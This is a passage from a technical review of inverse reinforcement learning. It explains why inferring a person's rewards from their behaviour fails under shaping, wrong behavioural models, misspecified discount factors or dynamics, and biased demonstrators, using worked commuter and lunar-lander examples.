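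Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, studied which predictions pass this test. The left-or-right example is small enough to check by hand.

| Change to the original example | Left's lead under the true reward | Left's lead under the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A toll of 2 for going left | −1 | −1 |
| Every reward doubles | 2 | 2 |
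| The reward for going right rises by half | 1 | −3.5 |
| The discount factor falls to 0.88 | 1 | −0.67 |
| The destinations swap | 1 | −17 |

The toll is safe because it adds the same known amount to both reward functions, so they still differ only by shaping. Closing off an option is safe for the same reason, as long as the remaining options lead where they did before. Raising the reward for one action by a percentage is not safe, because the amount added depends on the level of that reward, which behaviour doesn't reveal. For example, a 50% raise adds 0 to a reward of 0 and 4.5 to a reward of 9.

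Predictions about welfare are less robust than predictions about choices. Shaping lowers the value of each state by its potential both before and after a toll is introduced, so every reward function in the feasible set implies the same loss of welfare from the toll. When every reward doubles, these functions still predict the same choices but imply different gains in welfare, because the potential doubles too.

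To rely on a prediction of the safe kind, the analyst must know that the policy leaves the dynamics and the discount factor unchanged, and must be able to express the change in units of reward. A toll in pounds needs a conversion rate, which might come from how the person already trades tolls against minutes. A toll can also change the dynamics if it drives enough people off the motorway to make jams less likely. When the reward functions in the feasible set give conflicting answers, the analyst can report the whole range. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) develops ways to compute such ranges. If a range lies entirely on one side of zero, it can be enough to settle a decision even when nobody knows which reward function is true.

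## Proofs about the effect of a wrong model of the person

The proofs so far assume that the analyst knows how a person's rewards produce their choices. An analyst who is wrong about this can rule out the person's true rewards. Suppose someone takes a reward of 1 now over a reward of 2 three steps later. They discount by a factor of 0.7 per step, so the later reward is worth only 2 × 0.343 ≈ 0.69 to them when they choose. An analyst who assumes a factor of 0.9 multiplies by 0.729 instead, and must conclude that the later reward is less than 1.37, since the person would otherwise have waited for it.

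If the choices are noisy, the analyst infers an exact value for the later reward, but it is still wrong. With a noise scale of 1, the person takes the immediate reward 58% of the time. An analyst who knows that the immediate reward is 1 then infers that the later one is 0.94. The person seems to like the later reward slightly less than the immediate one, when they actually like it twice as much. More observations would only make the analyst more certain of 0.94. The analyst can't detect the error from the fit either, because a reward of 0.94 discounted at 0.9 predicts the observed 58% exactly.

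Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) give a similar example in *Human irrationality*. A walker sees only the nearer of two rewards, and an analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality wrongly infers that the walker does not much prefer the farther one.

False beliefs can mislead an analyst in the same way. Suppose the back road always gives a commuter a reward of −2, while the motorway gives −1 when clear and −4 in a jam. Jams occur on a quarter of mornings, so the motorway averages −1.75. But the commuter believes that jams occur on half of all mornings, and so expects an average of −2.5. With a noise scale of 1, they take the back road 62% of the time. An analyst who assumes that the commuter knows the real frequency infers that the back road is better by 0.5. If a car acts on this inference, it takes the back road every day, and the commuter loses an average of 0.25 per trip compared with the motorway.

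### Separating wants from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that an analyst cannot correct a wrong model of a person by inferring the person's biases along with their reward function from behaviour alone. They call the behavioural model a *planner*. It is the rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all of the person's biases, false beliefs and limitations. In their proof, the analyst knows the environment and the person's entire policy but doesn't know the planner in advance, and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce that policy.

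Any reward function is compatible with the observed policy, because some planner maps it to that policy. For example, one planner outputs the observed policy whatever the reward function is.

This limits how well a machine can be guaranteed to act on the person's behalf. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and a car has to choose between a motorway and another road. Its worst mistake is to take a road worth −1 when the other is worth 1, which gives a regret of 2. If it takes the motorway with probability p, its regret is 2(1 − p) when the motorway is the good road and 2p when it is the bad one. These add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more. The same argument works in any environment, because a policy's regret under a reward function and its regret under the negative of that function always add up to the full range from best to worst. So whatever the machine does, its regret is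 at least half the maximum under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann took this result from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals.

Watching the person in a second environment can resolve the ambiguity from shaping, but it doesn't help here, because that method relies on a known behavioural model to connect one reward function to both sets of choices. A planner that ignores rewards can account for the person's choices in any number of environments.

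### Why simplicity doesn't help

When many hypotheses fit the same data, a natural response is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't rescue the inference. They measure the complexity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. For a person who always takes the 1 now, the candidates include these:

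| What the person wants | How they choose |
|---|---|
| Both rewards, and the later one twice as much | They look ahead but discount steeply |
| Nothing | They take the immediate reward regardless of what they want |
| To take the immediate reward, for its own sake | They pick whatever is best at this moment |
| To avoid taking the immediate reward | They pick whatever is worst at this moment |
| To avoid both rewards, and the later one twice as much | They look ahead, discount steeply and aim for the worst result |

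The three explanations in the middle are *degenerate*, meaning they restate the behaviour without explaining it. They are also simple, because each can be built by adding a few instructions to the explanation with the shortest program. One instruction applies that explanation's planner to its reward function, which gives the person's policy. A few more turn the policy into any of the degenerate explanations. For example, a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else gives the third row. So if the shortest explanation takes a million bits, the degenerate ones might take a million and a few hundred.

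The last row reverses the sign of the first row's reward function and makes the planner reverse it back. That adds almost nothing to the length of the program, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with qualitative arguments, that the explanation most people would accept, such as the first row, is much more complex than the degenerate ones. An acceptable account of a real person would have to state the size of every bias in every situation. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that between cultures, within them, and even with their own earlier judgements.

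One reply is that program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the acceptable explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this and restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, those in which operations like negation and picking a maximum are short. How to define a reasonable language is an open problem. But such a single-character language is little help in practice, because designing it requires already knowing the acceptable explanation.

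Another reply is that apparent biases may be sensible ways for a limited brain to save effort, so an analyst could still treat people as optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that this seems extremely difficult to work out in practice and requires assuming that human goals are roughly those of evolution.

People routinely judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and suggest building a minimal set of them into IRL. Boltzmann rationality is one, but Armstrong and Mindermann consider it too strong because it leaves out systematic bias.

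Weaker assumptions can be enough to choose between explanations that fit equally well, if the data are rich enough. Suppose an analyst varies the delay in the opening example and finds that the person takes the immediate reward 40% of the time when the later one is one step away and 58% when it is three steps away. If the later reward is equally good whenever it arrives, and the person discounts by the same factor at each step, only a discount factor of 0.7 and a reward of 2 fit both figures. But the same figures also fit a more patient person, with a discount factor of 0.9, and a reward that spoils, like ice cream, from 1.56 after one step to 0.94 after three, so the analyst has to know whether the reward spoils to tell the two explanations apart.

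An analyst could also learn someone's planner from tasks with a known reward, such as a game with a fixed score, and apply it to other tasks. This assumes that the person cares about the score and makes the same kinds of mistakes in both settings. Shah and colleagues tried learning the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps in 2019, but met significant practical challenges, according to Skalse and Abate.

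### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Every method has to assume some behavioural model, so it matters how wrong that model can be before the inferred reward is wrong too. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define this tolerance precisely. Let f be the model the analyst assumes and g the one the person follows, so that a person with true reward function R behaves according to g(R). With unlimited data, the analyst arrives at some reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The model f is *robust to misspecification* with g if every such R′ is equivalent to R, whatever R is. The definition also requires that f would give an equivalent reward function if it were correct, that g never produces a policy that is impossible under f, and that f and g are not identical.

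Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether two reward functions are equivalent. The looser one requires them to have the same best policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates under the looser standard | Errors it tolerates under the stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong noise scale |
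| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong noise scale, and others with no simple description | A wrong noise scale |

Under the optimality model, the analyst assumes that the person takes all of the best actions and no others. If the person ever leaves out one of the best actions or takes a worse one, the inferred reward function has the wrong best policies.

Boltzmann rationality is a more robust assumption. Suppose a commuter takes the better of two roads 60% of the time, however much better it is. The analyst will always infer an advantage of ln 1.5 = 0.41, which identifies the better road but not the real size of the preference. The inferred preference can therefore be in the right direction despite many kinds of carelessness, but not when a bias is strong enough to make the worse action more common. For the impatient person in the opening example, waiting is the better action at a discount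 factor of 0.9, but they take the immediate reward more often than not.

Assuming the wrong noise scale only rescales the inferred reward if the person's true noise scale is the same everywhere. Suppose a commuter chooses carefully at home but carelessly at a junction late in the trip. Under Boltzmann rationality, an analyst who assumes a single noise scale still finds the best policy but may rank the others wrongly.

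### Arbitrarily small errors

Skalse and Abate also proved in 2023 that none of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, even under the looser standard. But they wrote that if the assumed discount factor and dynamics were nearly right, the best policies under the inferred reward would "presumably" be similar to the best policies under the true reward.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that even a very small mistake in the discount factor or the dynamics can cause a large error in the inferred reward function. They replaced the yes-or-no standards with the STARC distance, which runs from 0 to 1, and called a model ε-robust if the inferred reward function is always within ε of the true one. If actions have some effect on what happens next, then with any mistake in the discount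 factor, none of the three models is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. The same holds for any mistake in the dynamics. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two reward functions after standardisation.

The left-or-right example shows how a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can matter. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.9 and the analyst assumes 0.899. A reward function that gives −899 for going right and 101 for every step in B fits perfectly under the analyst's assumption, because these rewards cancel at 0.899. At the true discount factor, going right is worth −899 + 909 = 10. A machine that used this reward function with the true discount factor would therefore go right, although the person prefers left.

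A wrong model of the dynamics has the same effect, through redistribution. An analyst who believes that jams occur on 25% of mornings, when the true figure is 26%, cannot rule out the jam-lover's reward function.

Skalse and Abate's other result concerns errors in the observed policy, which could come from a slightly wrong behavioural model or a finite sample. They proved that when the observed policy is slightly off, no continuous behavioural model (one in which small changes in reward produce small changes in behaviour) guarantees a STARC distance below 1. Suppose a commuter prefers the motorway by 0.01 and therefore takes it 50.25% of the time. An analyst who records 49.75% infers the opposite preference, 0.01 for the back road. Because STARC ignores scale, the STARC distance is the largest possible, even though acting on the inferred preference would reduce the commuter's reward by only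 0.01 a day.

Skalse and Abate show in their longer paper that requiring all reward functions to have the same overall size does not exclude such near-indifference, because adding a large shaping term to both of the tiny preferences brings them to the required size without affecting behaviour. Requiring a minimum size after removing the shaping would exclude these pairs, but it would also amount to assuming that the person is never nearly indifferent.

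The results on discounting and dynamics are harder to avoid. For every true reward function, some very different one fits the behaviour, so knowing that the true one is of a common type doesn't help. Having the method favour certain answers isn't enough either, because if two people with very different reward functions behave identically, the method gives the same answer for both, and that answer cannot be close to both reward functions.

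Combining the two kinds of restriction can work. If the true reward and the inferred one both depend only on the current state and action, redistribution is impossible and the theorem on dynamics no longer applies. Even then, an analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality gets the full ranking right only if the mistake in the dynamics has the same effect on behaviour as a wrong noise scale. If only one transition can carry a reward, the problem with discounting disappears, but only because the discount factor then doesn't affect which policy is best.

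Restrictions can make a big difference in a small problem. The analyst in the opening example knows everything except the size of the later reward. If they assume a discount factor of 0.69 when the true one is 0.7, they infer a reward of 2.09, close to the true value of 2.

### A bound on the error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They consider a reward function with a fixed form and unknown weights θ, such as the values of minutes and tolls. The analyst fits the weights by maximum likelihood under the assumed model. They measure the error in the reward as the squared distance between the fitted and true weights, and the error in the model as its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is zero only if the two match. If a commuter takes the motorway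 80% of the time, a model that predicts 66% has a divergence of about 0.05.

Their first theorem shows that, for any assumed model and any dataset of continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, a person can differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and still have true weights far from the inferred ones. The squared error in the inferred weights exceeds half of its largest possible value.

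In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. People with θ near 0 prefer low numbers and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones. The analyst sees a single choice of 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But the person has θ near 0, along with a quirk that makes numbers in a tiny interval around 1 a billion times more likely than the model predicts. If the interval is narrow enough, the person chooses a number in it less than once in a million times, so the model is almost exactly right about them. The observed choice is technically their most likely one, but it is not typical of them. Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice, since the quirk has to be exactly where the data fall.

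Their positive theorem assumes *strong log-concavity*. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the weights, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most

(2/c) × the average KL divergence,

where the average is over the states that the person visits. The reasoning is fairly simple. Using the wrong model lowers the log-likelihood of the true weights by at most the divergence per observation. Moving away from the best-fitting weights lowers it by at least c/2 times the squared distance. The true weights can therefore be no further from the best-fitting ones than the divergence allows.

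The bound depends heavily on c. With a divergence of 0.05, the squared error is at most 0.2 if c is 0.5 and at most 10 if c is 0.01, so the weights are off by at most 0.45 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. Low values of c can arise in ordinary choices. For a single choice between two roads that depends on one weight, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking the motorway. It is 0.16 for a commuter who takes the motorway 80% of the time and 0.01 for one who takes it 99% of the time.

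### When log-concavity fails

Hong and colleagues explain informally that, under this condition, an action that becomes less popular as a reward rises must not become more popular again as the reward rises further. They give a counterexample in a small grid, where going up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best action if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who usually goes up could have a θ of 1 or 9, and a slight error in the analyst's model of the person could change the inferred θ from one to the other. The same problem can arise whenever one action serves two purposes.

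The condition also fails when the data leave the weights ambiguous. If two sets of weights predict the same behaviour, the likelihood is flat between them and c is zero. For instance, a single choice between two roads cannot separate the value of a minute from the value of a pound. Taken literally, the condition must hold in every state, so it fails in this example. The argument for the bound needs the curvature only on average over the data, so data from roads with different times and tolls could still be enough. Hong and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate subject and assume a unique best answer, but their bound weakens as the data become closer to ambiguous.

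They also bound the divergence that particular biases cause. For an incorrect discount factor, it is at most

2kR|γ₁ − γ₂| ÷ ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)),

where k is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and true discount factors. A similar formula covers false beliefs about the dynamics. These formulas can be very loose. In the opening example the bound is 53, while the actual divergence is 0.07.

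The main theorem gives a much tighter bound there. If the analyst knows that the later reward lies between 0 and 2, c is about 0.10 and the squared error is at most 1.4. The actual squared error, from inferring 0.94 instead of 2, is 1.1. This error is within the bound but still large enough to reverse the order of the two rewards, so the analyst gets the person's preference the wrong way round.

### Why the two groups disagree

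The theorems don't contradict each other, because they measure different things under different assumptions.

| | Hong and colleagues' bound | Skalse and Abate's 2024 results |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the reward | Squared distance between weights | STARC distance |
| What the guarantee must cover | The true weights, on average over datasets and visited states | Every possible true reward and every reward function that fits |
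| Ambiguity | Excluded by assumption | Included |

The choice of distance alone can change which of two inferences counts as more accurate. Inferring −0.01 instead of 0.01 for the motorway gives a squared error of 0.0004 and a STARC distance of 1, while inferring 13.9 instead of 1.39 gives a squared error of 156 and a STARC distance of 0. Skalse and Abate criticise the squared distance for this reason. They also object that most real problems don't have a unique best-fitting reward function, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether log-concavity is typical. Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limitations, and warn that someone who relies on the bound when its conditions fail could make a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

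The bound is more relevant for an analyst with a few well-chosen features and varied data, who can estimate c before relying on the bound. Skalse and Abate's results are more relevant for a flexible reward function, such as a neural network with a separate value for every situation, unless something else rules out the extreme candidates. Hong and colleagues' experiments, covered in the next section, are of the first kind.

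### Theorems from 2025 and 2026

Newer theorems give guarantees for small errors by adding assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) fixes part of the reward in advance, much as economists do with an anchor action. The error in the reward then grows at most in proportion to the error in the logarithm of the estimated policy, multiplied by factors for how well the data cover the relevant states and by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result on small policy errors, because the bound limits only the size of the error, and a nearly indifferent commuter's preference can still come out reversed. Small errors in the probabilities of rare actions can also have a large effect, because mistaking 0.1% for 0.2% changes the logarithm by as much as mistaking 40% for 80%.

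Preference comparisons may cope better with inexact dynamics. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies settings where the learner estimates a hidden state imperfectly. The resulting bias has two parts, one proportional to ε/√ζ and the other to √ζ, where ε is the average error in the estimates and ζ is the strength of a stabilising term that the analyst chooses. Setting ζ roughly equal to ε makes both parts proportional to √ε, so reducing the average error by a factor of 100 reduces the bias by a factor of about 10.

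*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows the behavioural model to be wrong, but its guarantee covers predicted behaviour, not rewards. As the data grow, the remaining error depends on how closely the model can match what people do. Even a model that matches behaviour exactly can give the wrong reward, as when the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.9 for the impatient person and infers 0.94.

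A theorem in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does cover rewards, and it requires only that a reward function close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour. The learned reward then transfers about as well as the demonstrator performs, apart from sampling error. For the impatient person, the reward that explains the behaviour is 0.94, which is not close to the true reward of 2. An analyst who wants to use the theorem therefore needs evidence from outside the demonstrations that the person's biases are small.

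## Tests with demonstrators whose true reward is known

Theorems bound the error in an inferred reward, but the bounds are often so loose that the typical error remains unknown. Researchers can measure the error if they set the goal themselves. They give a program a reward function, or a person a task with a stated aim, then record the behaviour, infer a reward function from it, and compare the result with the goal they set.

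Simulated demonstrators make these tests easy because researchers know the reward function exactly and can add one bias at a time. They can also infer the reward twice, once with the correct behavioural model and once with a wrong one, so that any difference in the error comes from the model. However, simulated biases are simpler than human ones, since each follows a formula and usually stays the same throughout the demonstration. The analyst also tends to search a short list of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, whereas a list drawn up for a real person might leave out something they care about.

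Human demonstrators have real biases, but nobody can look up their reward functions. Chan, Critch and Dragan give this as their reason for using simulation in *Human irrationality*. Experimenters also can't choose which bias a volunteer will have, and most people have a mixture. Asking volunteers what they want doesn't help much, because their answers are also behaviour that has to be interpreted, and a wrong assumption about how people report their wishes would go unnoticed. Assigning a goal or paying for results solves part of the problem. But volunteers may also want to finish early or show off, and a goal adopted for ten minutes is a poor substitute for what a person wants from a career or a marriage.

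### Eight simulated biases

A perfect planner would use the Bellman equation to value each action. Chan and colleagues created biased demonstrators by altering one part of the equation at a time.

| Bias | How the simulated person departs from perfect planning |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Makes mistakes, but costly ones less often |
| Illusion of control | Misjudges how predictable the outcomes of actions are |
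| Optimism or pessimism | Thinks good outcomes more likely, or less likely, than they are |
| Prospect bias | Feels large gains and losses less than proportionally, and weighs losses differently from gains |
| Extremal | Cares about the best moment of a journey, not the total |
| Myopic discounting | Has too low a discount factor |
| Short horizon | Plans only a fixed number of steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Is especially impatient about the near future |

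The first tests used 20 randomly generated MDPs, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states carried rewards, each with four possible values, giving 64 possible reward functions. The researchers picked one, simulated a person acting on it for 3, 15 or 30 steps, and calculated the exact posterior over all 64. They scored the result by log loss, the negative logarithm of the posterior probability of the true reward function. An analyst who has no data and treats all 64 as equally likely scores ln 64 = 4.16, and one who is certain of the true reward function scores 0.

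When the analyst knew the bias and its strength, most biases helped the analyst infer the reward. With 30 steps of data, every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting that gave a lower log loss than a perfect planner did. Optimism did best, followed by a form of the illusion of control and then Boltzmann rationality with a noise scale of 0.1. But the comparison used the best-performing strength of each bias, so it shows that a helpful amount exists, not that people have that amount. The best setting for the illusion of control actually describes the opposite bias, in which someone treats a 90% chance as if it were about 55%.

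A demonstrator's bias can make its reward easier to infer, as a small grid with a hole in it shows. Two squares carry rewards, and falling into the hole carries a penalty of 10. If the far reward is worth 4, a perfect planner walks round the hole to reach it whether the near one is worth 0 or 1, so its route doesn't reveal the near reward's value. A demonstrator who plans only five steps ahead goes to the near reward if it is worth anything. Optimism can also reveal which reward is larger. At certain squares beside the hole, an optimist takes the risk and heads straight for the larger reward, while a perfect planner backs away whichever is larger.

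Behaviour gives information about a reward only if a different reward would have changed it. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems optimal behaviour is identical under every candidate reward. In the same problems, Boltzmann-rational behaviour identifies the reward completely, because how often the demonstrator makes mistakes shows how strong its preferences are.

Far-sighted behaviour was also uninformative in a driving simulation where a car had to merge into traffic. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if their reward function gave speed enough weight, and otherwise merged between two cars. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four candidate reward functions. The researchers ran both Bayesian IRL and a method that looks for a single best-fitting reward function. The table gives the log losses from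 Bayesian IRL as probabilities.

| Steps planned ahead | Typical probability given to the true reward | Cosine similarity of the best-fitting reward to the true one | Normalised return from driving by the best-fitting reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Random guessing among the four candidates would be right 25% of the time, so Bayesian IRL learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted driver. The last two columns also show that accuracy and performance are only loosely related, since the most accurate reward did not produce the best driving. A cosine similarity of 0.350 means that the inferred weights pointed about 70 degrees away from the true ones, yet the car using them still earned a return of 0.856, perhaps because most rewards in this task lead to the same manoeuvre.

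### Assuming the wrong bias

These results depend on the analyst knowing the demonstrator's bias. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with an analyst who treated every demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational with a noise scale of 0.1. The harm from this mistake was far larger than the differences between biases, and the posterior could be worse than the prior, in which case the analyst would have done better to ignore the data.

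A posterior can be worse than no information because the analyst can become confident of the wrong answer. If the true reward function ends up with a probability of 1 in 200, the log loss is 5.3, compared with 4.16 for the blind guess. This can easily happen at the low noise scale of 0.1, where the analyst gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 against an action that is worse by 1. A single short-sighted step by the demonstrator can then nearly rule out the true reward function. Assuming more noise would probably have made the analyst less wrong but slower to learn. Log loss is also a strict measure, since it penalizes misplaced confidence even where the inferred reward would lead to the right action.

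A roughly correct model of the demonstrator's bias often removed most of the risk of inferring the wrong reward. In many cases, an analyst who knew the kind of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even an analyst who confused a short horizon with a low discount factor, which are different forms of short-sightedness, did significantly better than one who left short-sightedness out. These results suggest that a list of common biases from psychology could help, but they are less useful for people with several biases at once, because the simulations tested biases separately.

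In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah and colleagues tried to learn the demonstrator's bias from data. They trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning, without specifying the bias in advance, and then used the network to infer rewards. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the accuracy lost by replacing an exact planner with an approximate network outweighed the gain. Chan and colleagues, who describe the benefit as very limited, therefore gave their own analyst a perfect model of each bias to measure how much a better method could gain. Hong and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult.

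An analyst can also be wrong about which options a person had. Suppose a commuter takes the back road every day because the car lacks the electronic tag that the motorway requires. An analyst who thinks both roads were open infers a strong preference for the back road, even if the commuter would take the motorway every day with a tag. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) found that some mistakes about the available options lead a robot to believe the opposite of the truth, while others make no difference on average. Overlooking an option can be harmless if the person chooses by the softmax rule, because the odds between two options then don't depend on any third. For example, an analyst who doesn't know about a cycle path can still learn how the two roads compare from the days when the commuter drives.

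Reward inference can still succeed when people hold false beliefs, if the analyst collects a different kind of data. In a simulation in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), two people want a robot to reach the same goal, but one falsely believes that the robot can move through walls. That person places a high value on the corners of the map because the goal always seems to be a short path away. Both people compare short pieces of the robot's journey, scoring each piece by the rewards along it plus the value they place on where it ends. The researchers estimated the rewards and these values separately, and recovered a reward function that matched the people's preferences despite the false belief.

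A person's rewards are easiest to separate from their beliefs when two pieces of a journey end in the same place. The person's belief about what comes next then adds the same amount to both scores, so the difference between the scores depends only on the rewards. The researchers removed all such pairs from one experiment to make the problem harder. The method relies on people scoring the pieces in the assumed way, which the simulated people did by design.

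### How fast the error grows

Hong and colleagues studied how the error in the inferred reward changes as a demonstrator gradually departs from the assumed model, which is closer to the question a practical analyst faces. Under their theorems, a tiny bias can cause a huge error in contrived cases, and they wanted to know whether ordinary biases do the same.

One set of tests used three small grids, each with a goal, some lava and a waypoint. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 3, which the analyst had to infer. A simulated person could instead settle at the waypoint for a reward of 1. This was safer because they slipped in an unintended direction on 30% of moves. One simulated person underestimated the chance of slipping and so headed for the goal too readily. Another discounted the future too steeply and so settled for the waypoint too often. The analyst assumed that both were noisily optimal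 and had correct beliefs.

In all three grids, when the person's behaviour diverged only slightly from the model, the squared error in the inferred value of the goal was also small, and it grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased. The same false belief caused a larger error in one grid than in the others, but it also changed behaviour more there. The divergence in behaviour is therefore a better indicator of the error than how wrong the person's beliefs are.

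These good results may partly come from the set-up. The reward had one unknown number, and the analyst considered only values from 1 to 4. The true value was 3, so an overestimate could never have a squared error above 1. A demonstrator who ignores the danger of slipping makes the goal look more valuable than it is, so this limit could account for part of the flattening in the curve. The researchers also calculated the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, which removes the error that a short record would add.

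They then used Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown was the pad's horizontal position, on a scale from 0 to 1. One set of simulated pilots misjudged the engines' thrust, and another had not finished training. For each setting, they drew ten datasets of 10,000 observations. The error again rose less than proportionally with the divergence.

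These half-trained pilots stay equally bad throughout the record, whereas a real novice improves. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives proofs for two kinds of demonstrator who learn while the analyst watches. The first kind is guaranteed only to make mistakes that become negligible on average. An analyst can find good actions by copying this learner's latest choice, but no method is guaranteed to recover the size of the rewards. For example, a film viewer who gives up on horror after two attempts and switches to thrillers shows which they prefer, but not by how much. The second kind chooses noisily according to estimates that approach the true rewards. The analyst can recover this learner's rewards from the long-run frequency of each choice, if the noise scale and the sum of the rewards are known.

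Differences between the tests explain much of the apparent conflict between Hong and colleagues' results and the finding that a wrong model can be worse than no data. Hong and colleagues started from an unbiased demonstrator and gradually added bias, while Chan and colleagues compared biased demonstrators with a model that allowed for almost no mistakes. One study used log loss, which has no upper limit, and the other used squared error in a number between 1 and 4, which does. Both sets of results are consistent with mild biases doing mild damage and strong biases being able to make the inferred reward useless. Neither set can show how large a real person's biases are.

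### Ten people and a lunar lander

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten human players, including members of their own Berkeley laboratory. They simplified the controls for the players and trained one program to imitate all ten together. The players tended not to account properly for gravity. They crashed before moving far enough sideways, especially in the two versions of the game with an off-center pad. An analyst who assumed these flights were skilled would tend to conclude that the players were aiming short of the pad.

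The researchers tested whether a better model of the players would give a better estimate of the pad's position. They built a series of models by mixing a near-optimal pilot with the program that imitated the players, ranging from all pilot to all imitation. As the human share rose, both the divergence and the squared error in the pad's position fell, and no small error in the model produced a terrible estimate. They present these results as graphs and don't give a figure for the error under the near-optimal model. In a second version, they kept the near-optimal model and varied the human share of the demonstrator instead, with similar results.

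This is direct evidence from human behaviour, but the models improve in an unusually convenient way. Each one blends optimal play with an imitation of the players, so every step in the series must bring the model closer to them. A scientist improving a model of people has no such guide, and might correct the model's treatment of gravity while getting reaction times wrong. Pooling the players also removes the differences between them, so the imitation program may not fly like any of the ten. The position of a landing pad is simpler than most things people want, since it is one number that the players could see on the screen.

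### Assigned goals and human judges

Other human studies test something weaker than the error in the inferred reward. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) summarise a politeness experiment by Yoon and colleagues (2020). Participants imagined that someone had asked for their opinion of, say, a cake, and chose one of eight replies, such as "not amazing". The experimenters asked them to be informative, kind, or both. The model of their choices was a softmax rule with separate weights on conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a certain balance between the two.

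The fitted weights on truth and kindness moved in line with the instructions. The estimated balance that speakers wanted to project, on a scale from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information, was 0.49 for people asked to be informative, 0.37 for those asked to be kind and 0.36 for those asked to be both. So the method can detect which goal a group received, although the projected balance barely differs between kindness alone and the mixture. The method cannot show that 0.49 is correct, because the instruction to be informative doesn't specify a value.

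The figure of 0.49 also suggests that people don't simply replace their own values with an assigned goal. Participants asked only to be informative still chose replies that projected a nearly even balance, and they put more weight on how they came across than the other two groups did. Murthy and colleagues report that the same instructions shifted the fitted weights of language models more. So if an inferred reward differs from the assigned one, the method may be at fault, or the participant may also have been pursuing something else.

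*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses a different standard, comparing its model's inferences with those of human judges who saw the same choices. In one kind of story, a person walking to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and goes into it, although another branch of the shop was closer to where they started. Someone who had planned on doughnuts would have gone to the closer branch. The model, which allows for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, can explain the detour as giving in to temptation after planning to eat well. The judges also attributed such choices to systematic departures from optimal behaviour.

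Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people rely on common assumptions when they work out what others want. A model that reproduces the judges' inferences has captured some of those assumptions, which could not have come from behaviour alone. Its agreement with the judges doesn't measure accuracy, however, because the walker is fictional and the judges could share a mistake.

### Known payoffs and mistaken beliefs

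If researchers know what a person is trying to achieve, they can use the person's choices to infer beliefs instead of goals. In laboratory experiments, researchers set the goal by paying subjects for correct answers. Rawat and Rust report that Mu and colleagues (2025) traced subjects' poor choices in such experiments to beliefs that depart from Bayes' rule, the correct way to combine evidence with prior knowledge.

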